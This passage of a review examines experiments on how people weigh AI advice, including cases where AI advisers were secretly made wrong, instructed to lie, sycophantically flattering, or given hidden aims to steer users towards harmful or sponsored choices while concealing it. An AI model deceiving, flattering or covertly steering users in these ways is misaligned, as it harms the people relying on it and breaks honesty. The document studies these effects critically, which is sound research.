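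Musso and Kappes showed that a general distrust of AI has little effect on how far people follow a particular piece of advice from it. Antipov concludes that the results cast doubt on the idea that scepticism about AI protects people from manipulation. This goes further than the evidence, because Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's advice was good, and a sceptic who follows good advice has not been manipulated.

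Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, also tested for aversion to AI with money at stake. In three experiments, 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, and the paper's title suggests appreciation rather than aversion. In a survey of 836 British retail investors cited by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), 54% had used AI to get investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. When Gertjan Verdickt and colleagues asked 3,600 Americans to imagine receiving stock-market advice, trust in the AI adviser depended on who they were and what they already knew about AI, according to the University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024).

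### Advice in conversation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people talk to their adviser, whereas participants in the investment experiments received a recommendation they could not discuss. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

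Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and as more rational and convincing by similar margins. They also rated it 0.63 standard deviations higher on what the researchers called sycophancy. Participants rated this by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "the adviser reassured me about my initial plan." The transcripts support the sycophancy ratings, since 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was planning to do, compared with 47% of the human ones. The AI never challenged people outright, and humans did so in only 3% of conversations.

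People apparently noticed that the AI agreed with them but did not treat this as a warning sign. The more an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was (a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers). Agreement is a poor guide to whether an adviser is manipulative if the adviser flatters everyone. People carry this mistake over from dealing with one another, and it matters more with an adviser that agrees more often.

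Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The evidence that advice made no difference is weaker for the AI than for people. The AI group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, and the data are compatible with an effect of AI advice anywhere from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

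One reason the more trusted adviser had no more influence is that both kinds of adviser recommended similar donations. Among advisers who named a figure, the AI ones suggested £36.70 on average and the human ones £35.90. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it moved towards the user's view. An adviser that mostly endorses what someone already plans to do has little room to change it, and people's initial decisions strongly predicted their final ones. Because the AI hardly pushed participants to change their decisions, the donations do not show that they resisted it.

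The trust ratings also need careful interpretation, because people may have rated the AI highly for making more effort to help, or appearing to, and not for being an AI. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. The AI also gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. Everyone in the AI group believed they were talking to an AI, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed it was human. The main results held when the researchers excluded participants who doubted that their adviser was human.

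### The wider pattern

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies from 2003 to 2024 in which people dealt with either a machine or a person and the two performed equally well. The table gives some of the average differences, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means that the measure was lower for the machine than for the person.

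| Response to the partner | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance and risk-taking | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Responsibility for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Helping and sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

Participants thought the machine advisers were less competent than the human ones but relied on them just as much. The two performed equally well, so participants' reliance matched the advisers' actual performance better than their opinions did. The evidence for equal reliance is strong, but the result for stated trust is compatible with a small preference for humans.

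These averages cover very different machines, including physical robots and systems that a hidden researcher operated. The gap in perceived competence was 0.67 for physical machines but only 0.23 for virtual ones, which are closer to a chatbot. Results also varied widely between studies. About three quarters of the variation in stated-trust results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so an average near zero does not mean that people usually trust machines and people equally. The studies also end in 2024, and Maier and colleagues' participants, who talked to a much newer system, rated the AI higher.

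People assign less responsibility to machines than to other people, which matters for vigilance because accountability helps keep human speakers honest. If people rely on a machine as much as on a person but hold it less responsible, they have less of this protection, unless they hold the company behind it responsible instead. In studies with live interaction, though, the gap in responsibility was small and not statistically significant.

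### Why stated trust and reliance come apart

People choosing an adviser compare two sources, whereas people revising an estimate compare one source's answer with their own. Someone who would prefer a human adviser may still trust an AI's judgement about shares more than her own, and once she has been given the AI's recommendation, the human is no longer an option. In Musso's second experiment, people's intentions to take advice from each source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between the two did.

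When people receive a specific recommendation, they can also check its content. Musso and Kappes suggest that people dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether its advice is useful, so the dislike recedes when the advice looks convincing. This fits the idea that people check the content of what AI tells them, as they do with human speakers. Similarly, *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the nature of health advice often mattered more than its source.

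People also want things from an adviser besides accuracy. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes scenario studies in which people were more likely to listen to a romantic partner's investment advice than to an AI's. Feeling that the adviser cared about their financial well-being mattered more than confidence in the adviser's ability to analyse data. In experiments by So, Sussman and Yang that MIT Sloan summarises, most people preferred a human to an AI of comparable competence and would pay more for one. But when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing, most preferred the AI because they were more comfortable telling it.

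It makes sense to care about an adviser's goodwill when the adviser might profit from misleading you. But in an investment game where neither the human nor the AI adviser has anything to gain, goodwill has little to do with whether the recommendation is right, so it is reasonable for a judge to prefer the human and still follow both equally.

### Does trust in AI grow from distrust of people?

Preferences may also depend on what people think of the humans available. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, propose a mechanism they call deferred trust, in which people who distrust others turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. For each, the students chose an AI chatbot,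 a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide.

The students chose adults 35% of the time, the chatbot 28% and peers 25%. Their choices varied widely by topic. In a group of nine mostly factual situations they chose the chatbot 74% of the time, while they tended to take social and moral questions to people. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict who would choose the chatbot, using the students' backgrounds and their earlier ratings of how much they trusted each kind of guide. In the three situations the researchers examined closely, students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the chatbot.

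The association is weak, however. When comparing a student who chose the chatbot with one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher 61%, 54% and 63% of the time in the three situations, with large variation between test runs. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The paper emphasises a different measure, average precision, on which the model scored between 0.86 and 0.88. But random rankings would already score about 0.8, because the paper's other figures imply that about 80% of the students chose the chatbot in these situations. The model's predictions were right 61% to 71% of the time, which is worse than predicting the chatbot for everyone. The model was somewhat better at identifying the group of students who chose AI most often overall, scoring 74% on the ranking measure, but that group still chose AI only 33% of the time.

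The format of the study could also produce the association without any transfer of trust. A student who distrusts adults, peers and priests has only the two machines left, and may pick the chatbot as the least bad option while trusting it no more than other students do. The students also received no advice, so the study shows whom they would ask but not whether they would believe the answer. The researchers only observed existing differences in trust, so they cannot show that distrust of people caused the choices.

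An experiment reported in *谁更听信AI?* ("Who listens more to AI?") comes closer to a causal test. The researchers prompted 248 people to feel secure in their relationships, anxious about them or inclined to keep their distance, then gave them an advice-taking task. Across the research, people who were more anxious about relationships took more advice from AI, while their use of human advice did not change significantly. People inclined to keep their distance showed no significant preference for either source, although we would expect them to prefer AI if a general distrust of people led to reliance on it. Anxious people may instead be drawn to an adviser that cannot judge or reject them, much like the people with embarrassing problems. So there is some evidence that feelings about people affect the use of AI advice, but little evidence that trust in AI arises from distrust of humans.

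### Equal reliance and good judgment

It is tempting to read equal reliance on AI and people as a sign that nobody is checking the source. Whether that is right depends on how good the advice is. Suppose that Maria's errors and her adviser's errors are independent and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If σ is the typical size of each one's errors, the weight that makes her final estimate most accurate is

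w = σ²(own) / [σ²(own) + σ²(adviser)]

If she and her adviser are both typically wrong by $30, she should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is $15, the best weight is 0.8, and if it is $60, the best weight is 0.2. The formula doesn't depend on whether the adviser is human, so a perfectly vigilant judge would give equal weight to an AI and a person who are equally accurate. Only a judge with a prejudice for or against machines would treat them differently.

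Musso cites earlier work finding that AI financial advice performs about as well as human advice, and Zhou and colleagues selected studies in which the two performed equally well. In both cases, people with good judgment would rely on them equally. The formula assumes an honest adviser, though. An adviser who earns a commission will tend to err in a particular direction, and Maria should correct for that or give the advice less weight. But when neither adviser in an experiment has anything to gain, participants have no self-interested motive to detect through motivational vigilance.

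In *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, Yuan, Allott and Kissine designed an experiment to separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of reliability. Its 180 participants first judge whether general-knowledge statements are true, then see an AI and a human give conflicting answers and choose which to agree with. The researchers tell some participants that the AI is more accurate, tell others that the human is, and tell the rest nothing about accuracy. If people respond only to reliability, they should agree with an AI described as more accurate as often as they agree with a human described the same way. A difference would show that the label itself affects them.

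People can also rely on advice too little. A study in *Communications Psychology*, described in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), found that people adapt their use of advice but still use it less than they could. A judge with a low weight of advice may therefore be ignoring good information.

The average weight of advice is closer to a measure of criterion than of sensitivity. For example, suppose two judges each receive ten good and ten bad recommendations from an AI. The first moves 0.43 of the way towards every recommendation, while the second moves 0.80 of the way towards the good ones and 0.06 towards the bad ones. Both have an average weight of 0.43, the same as Musso's participants, but only the second can tell good advice from bad. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice, as in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently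 Wrong?* (2026), can help distinguish the two kinds of judge.

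## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

It makes sense to follow an AI that is usually right, so researchers can't tell whether people are checking its advice just from seeing them follow it. To find out, researchers have to give people bad advice and see who rejects it.

Experiments that give participants wrong advice without telling them are better at showing whether people can detect a wrong answer than whether they were foolish to accept it. If Maria's chatbot has been right about nearly everything for a year, she has good reason to believe its next answer, even if a researcher has secretly made that answer wrong.

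### Right and wrong answers mixed

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven such questions, and most of them could consult a version of ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

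In the first experiment, people who worked alone got 46% of the questions right. Those who could consult the AI got 71% right when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. If giving the AI's answer counts as accepting a claim, sensitivity (d') was about 0.6 and the criterion (c) about −1.1, which means that participants were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and leaned heavily towards acceptance. Access to the AI also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

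Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a particular task, as they do with a calculator, but keep control of the reasoning. The results are consistent with cognitive surrender but don't prove it, because the researchers recorded participants' answers, not their thoughts. Someone who read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing would give the same answer as someone who copied the AI's answer.

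People often give these wrong answers without any help, so some of those who followed the AI would have made the same mistake alone. Only 20% of the people who consulted the AI rejected its wrong answers. If 46% of these people would otherwise have been right, as in the group without AI, then the AI led at least 26% of them, more than half of those who would have been right, to give a wrong answer.

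Averaged over the AI's right and wrong answers, though, people with access to it got about 51% of questions right, slightly more than people without it. The AI was right about as often as the participants were, so following it blindly was no worse than ignoring it. Participants would have benefited more if they had rejected its wrong answers while still following its right ones.

More time did not help people reject the AI's wrong advice. In the second experiment, they followed it 72% of the time when they had only 30 seconds per question and 75% of the time when they had no limit. Payment and feedback together did help. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, and accepted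 slightly more of its right ones.

| Third experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Most of the change was in sensitivity, meaning that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. They still did worse when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. Those given payment and feedback were right 64% of the time on the one question they had to answer alone, but only 46% of the time when the AI was wrong.

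In the first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to. In Musso and Kappes's investment experiments, by contrast, distrust of AI did little to reduce its influence. One possible reason is that anyone can solve the bat-and-ball question by thinking about it, whereas investors who can't predict prices have no alternative to the AI's advice, even if they distrust it.

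### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people who can't judge an answer still decline to give one when an AI is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. These details rarely appear in online text, and the AI model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made up a wrong answer. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know".

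In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication that used recorded AI answers to rule out technical failures, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. In the next three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The last of these displayed the AI's answer whether or not people wanted it.

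| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, confidence rated | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, payment rule repeated | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
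| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among unpaid participants, access to AI reduced the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some of them must have given up answers they would have got right, because using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge would have added wrong answers without removing right ones. Even so, average confidence was higher with AI, at 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 without it.

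The fall in "I don't know" is harder to interpret. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the average gain from giving it under this payment scheme is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

This is positive whenever p is above one half. A participant who believed that the AI gets two thirds of film questions right should therefore have answered every time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was unreliable, people who followed its advice cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants had no way of knowing beforehand that it was unreliable. Stronger chatbots, given the same questions by the researchers, often got all but the hardest right, so people used to such systems had some reason to expect a good answer. The experiments do confirm Magnus's point that a chatbot's tone doesn't reveal when its answer is a guess.

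Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong also means that the figures cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, or whether it leaves them better informed overall. Testing doctors only on cases they had misdiagnosed would likewise make consulting a doctor look dangerous. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect wherever an AI readily supplies a confident answer, but they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. In that case, answering instead of saying "I don't know" would often be an improvement. Film details also make the content check difficult, since most people know little to compare the answer with.

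People who stood to lose money asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the next) and gave more right answers when AI was available. Even when they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. This suggests that people had some doubts about the AI's answers and acted on them when money was at stake. However, the researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from using a search engine. Even with payment, people with AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. In the experiment that repeated the payment rule before each question, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without it lost about half a cent.

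### Learning from an adviser's record

Outside the laboratory, people use the same chatbot repeatedly and can learn how reliable it is. Cameron Jones and four colleagues studied this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each and rated their confidence. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water (it falls). The first participants got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

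Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered each one again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

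| Participant's view on the last question | Adviser | Feedback on earlier questions | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right (Experiment 3) | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
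| | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Sure (Experiment 4) | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation, and they followed an adviser with a good record more than one with a bad record. In Experiment 2, 128 students received no such feedback, and the adviser was as persuasive after four wrong answers in a row as after four right ones.

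In both experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to the last question, which made them easy to persuade. Experiment 3 therefore used the question that each of its 420 participants had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their average confidence was 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer on this question. Without feedback, 48% still gave up their right answer when the adviser had been wrong every time until then, and 38% did so when it had always been right. This difference could easily be due to chance. With feedback, only 21% followed the bad adviser, but 67% followed the good one.

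The last figure shows that feedback, though it helps people decide whom to trust, can leave them more exposed to a trusted adviser's mistakes. Seeing an adviser be right four times out of four made people more willing to abandon a right answer they had been nearly certain of when the adviser then gave a wrong one. Their reasoning was sound, even though it led to a mistake.

Some groups in Experiment 3 received a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer, with no conversation. Conversations changed far more minds than hints did (42% against 17% overall). With feedback, people also learned to follow good hints more than bad ones, and Jones and colleagues found no clear sign that a good record helped more in conversation than with hints. People may therefore learn about an AI adviser by noticing how often it is right, without building a relationship with it.

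Most people followed the AI the first time it disagreed with them, although the researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to relax as the adviser proved itself. Good answers could therefore add little to its influence. Bad answers reduced its influence, but only when people got feedback, and not always enough. In Experiment 1, 61% of the people whose adviser had always been wrong still followed it on the last question, although the group as a whole afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their own answers. The rest of the effect is still striking because the questions had only two options, so anyone who had concluded that the adviser was always wrong could have picked the other one.

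Participants also could not tell why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, they thought the bad adviser was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. So people who notice errors may still draw no conclusion about motives.

### The same task with human advisers

In Experiment 4, each of the 263 people receiving advice talked to either a newer model, GPT-5, or a fellow participant with the same instructions to argue for a given answer. Everyone received feedback. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI identified it as an AI. People gave the answer their adviser had argued for after 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of those with a human. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, 83% switched to the AI's answer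 and 50% to the human's.

A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the human. One explanation is that people think machines are more consistent, so they expect their past performance to continue. Another is that the human advisers often didn't understand why their answer was right. Even when they argued for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), while the AI did so in 5%. The AI's messages were also about four times as long. The experiment therefore compares a knowledgeable AI with untrained people and cannot show how the AI would compare with a physics teacher.

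Human advisers persuaded 65% of people on the last question when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively. Arguing for the truth appeared to help humans more than it helped the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Humans did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had initially rejected, succeeding 26% of the time. People may find it hard or uncomfortable to argue convincingly for something they believe is wrong, which benefits listeners.

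An AI offers less of this protection. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position, most often when it had to claim that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five (the correct answer is day nine). GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most often, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the remaining ones too.

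### When people notice that a claim is false

To find out when being right makes an AI more persuasive, Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the adviser's earlier record could have distorted the comparison. When the AI disagreed with people, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. The researchers estimated that this gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The gap widened almost entirely because confident people who were right were harder to mislead.

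The overall advantage arose partly because the AI occasionally gave up on a false claim. Without those conversations, the advantage falls just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence is stronger.

We would expect this result if the content check compares a claim with what the listener already knows. It also shows that the check can do little to help people who ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Confidence isn't a reliable sign of knowledge either. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those high-confidence answers were wrong.

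Arguments seem to give people something to check. In Experiment 3, without feedback, one-line hints on the early questions were no more persuasive when true (25%) than when false (32%), but conversations were far more persuasive when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

People did much better in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, in which 99 Polish students each read one dialogue where an AI gave a user advice about exercise and mental health. On average, they rated the accurate version 5.30 out of 7 for credibility. A version with moderate pseudoscience, such as the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain", scored 3.73. One with wholly invented science, in which muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign nerve pathways, scored 3.36.

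GPT-4 wrote all three dialogues in a similar style and at a similar length, so the students must have responded to the content. They probably knew enough about health for the false claims to sound odd, and the researchers had asked them to judge credibility, which encourages checking. They were also reading someone else's conversation, so the AI could not answer their objections. Still, the scores for pseudoscience were close to the middle of the scale, so many students did not reject it outright. The students' stated likelihood of sharing it was also not significantly lower than for the accurate dialogue.

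Students with more intellectual humility, meaning an awareness that one's own views may be wrong, gave lower ratings to the two pseudoscientific dialogues (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but not to the accurate one (−0.04). The researchers' main claim is that humility makes people more discerning without making them doubt everything. But each group had only 33 students, too few to estimate correlations precisely. By the usual test, neither of the stronger correlations differs significantly from the one for the accurate dialogue, so the selective effect is only a promising idea. The small groups may also explain why the students did not reliably rate the wildest claims below the moderate ones.

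Jones and colleagues found in their first three experiments that the AI was less successful with people who enjoy thinking hard, a related trait that psychologists call need for cognition. Its success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate initial answers, but the AI was no less successful with them. This is some evidence against Maynard's expectation that expertise protects people within their own field, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments hardly tested real experts.

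The researchers also used an AI model to label the adviser's tactics in 3,563 conversations. In the adviser's first message, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success once they accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the adviser used flattery. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. If it did, that would fit Maier and colleagues' finding that people see an agreeable adviser as less manipulative.

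### Citations that few people check

A reader who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer can still look at its sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations chosen randomly from earlier participants' questions.

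Ding and colleagues provide good evidence that citations raise trust. Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. They report that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. Relevant citations added 0.39 points, and random ones added 0.27 points less than that, a gain of only about 0.13 over no citations. Given how much the ratings varied, a difference that small could be chance.

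Participants checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. Checking meant hovering over a number to see the web address, so even these participants may not have read the source. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked, and when they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people may also have checked because they already doubted the answer. The researchers did not assign anyone to check, so they cannot separate these explanations. Either way, citations reassure people who don't check them while giving those people little protection.

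### What feedback adds

Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants did not trust an AI adviser less after resisting its false claims, although we would expect a listener who catches a speaker in a falsehood to be warier the next time. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong, so they were evidently noticing something. Yet by the last question, those who had resisted the bad adviser's claims were no warier of it than others were of the good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, in Ding and colleagues' study, people who had looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

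Feedback shows people who was right, so they can treat a disagreement as evidence about the adviser. In the terms of vigilance theory, the results of the content check can then inform the source check. Payment gives people a reason to act on doubts they already have, but it doesn't show them which answers are wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had payment without feedback, and most of their answers were still wrong when AI was available. Jones and colleagues' participants had feedback without payment for accuracy, and they learned to resist a bad adviser, though not completely. Shaw and Nave provided both, so the improvement they found could have come from either. None of these experiments tested whether people with money at stake would recognise a consistently wrong adviser without being told the answers.

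The feedback in these experiments was also unusually good. It was immediate and always correct, and the questions had a single right answer. Advice about a diet, a career or an investment may take years to prove right or wrong, and the outcome depends on much besides the advice. If Maria takes the DoubleCash card, she will know after a year what it has cost her, but she will not know what the other card would have cost unless she works it out herself.

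## Experiments in which the AI has a hidden aim

An adviser may be wrong because it has made a mistake or because somebody wants it to mislead. Jones and colleagues' participants could not tell which, even after four wrong answers in a row. In other experiments, researchers have given an AI a hidden aim that conflicts with the user's interests and measured what people chose. These experiments test motivational vigilance, which requires people to notice that the AI serves someone else and then give its advice less weight.

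An ideal listener would not suspect every assistant. Suppose that DoubleCash and a rival card are equally likely to be the better one for Maria, that honest assistants always recommend the better card, and that a share q of assistants recommend DoubleCash regardless, because the bank pays for it. If Maria's assistant recommends DoubleCash, the probability that it really is the better card is

P = 1 / (1 + q)

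If one assistant in ten is biased, this probability is 91%. If all of them are, it is 50%, the same as without any advice. So when hidden aims are rare, Maria is right to trust her assistant, although this leaves her exposed to the few that are biased. Researchers who give an AI a hidden aim raise q, the share of assistants that are biased, without telling participants, so the outcome depends on whether something in the conversation makes people suspicious.

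### Steering people towards a harmful choice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss either three purchases or three emotional problems with GPT-4o. For one purchase, participants read a request from an imaginary customer who wanted a fitness tracker, and saw four unbranded products, one of which suited the customer best. Of the others, one was available only by pre-order and had hardly any reviews, one cost more than the customer's budget, and one had subscription fees that would exceed the budget over time. For an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend, the best option was to deal with it actively, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

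Participants rated the options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral version of the AI tried to help them. A manipulative version had instructions to steer them towards one harmful option. It got 100 points if they chose that option, 50 if they chose another harmful one and none for the best one. A third version had the same aim and a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

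| | Neutral AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Purchases: ended with the best option | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 41% |
| Emotional problems: ended with the best option | 66% | 37% | 40% |
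| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of influence | 3% | 8% | 10% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. For purchases, its abstract gives 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the AI with a hidden aim, and 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral AI. The researchers also counted a move from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, so the share of people who ended with the best option measures the damage more clearly.

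Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. But they counted only the people who mentioned ulterior motives without being prompted, when asked for their general impressions, and others may have had suspicions they didn't write down. The suspicions people did express were mostly well founded, since only one of the 79 people with a neutral AI mentioned any. The list of tactics did not make the AI more effective. It may have made the AI easier to spot in the purchasing decisions, although the difference between 13% and 29% is only six people and could be chance.

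Since every group faced the same imaginary situations, the experiment shows that a hidden aim changes how people rank their options. It can't show how many of them would have paid for the tracker. Participants were choosing for someone else and would never own the product or pay its fees, so they had little reason to examine the options closely. The products had no brand names, so participants also couldn't consider reputation. They could still have checked the content by comparing each product's description with the customer's budget and needs, and so rejected the harmful ones. The AI persuaded many of them not to use that information.

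### Adverts inside the conversation

A hidden aim is most likely to be commercial. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 subtly promoted one of two products before participants made a hypothetical purchase. The assistant was told not to lie. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had promoted the other product. When asked, 61% said they had noticed the assistant trying to influence them. Noticing weakened the effect but did not remove it. The experiment compared steering toward one product with steering toward the other and did not include a neutral assistant, so some of the 61% might have said the same of one with no hidden aim.

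In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books search a large catalogue and choose a book they would then receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Readers used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. Because sponsorship was random, readers immune to the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

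| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

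The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that actually were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias was given a zero, and most people scored zero. Only 22% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did identified the promoted books with 80% accuracy.

These figures give a rough estimate of how sensitive people are to a chatbot's motives. The paper's results imply that about 10% of readers reported bias when the chatbot only showed sponsored books first. If that chatbot counts as the honest one, readers accepted it as unbiased 90% of the time and the persuasive one 78% of the time, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.5 and a criterion (c) of about −1.0. For the chatbot that hid its intentions, sensitivity was only about 0.25, close to the 0.2 for people judging whether other people are lying, although the tasks are very different.

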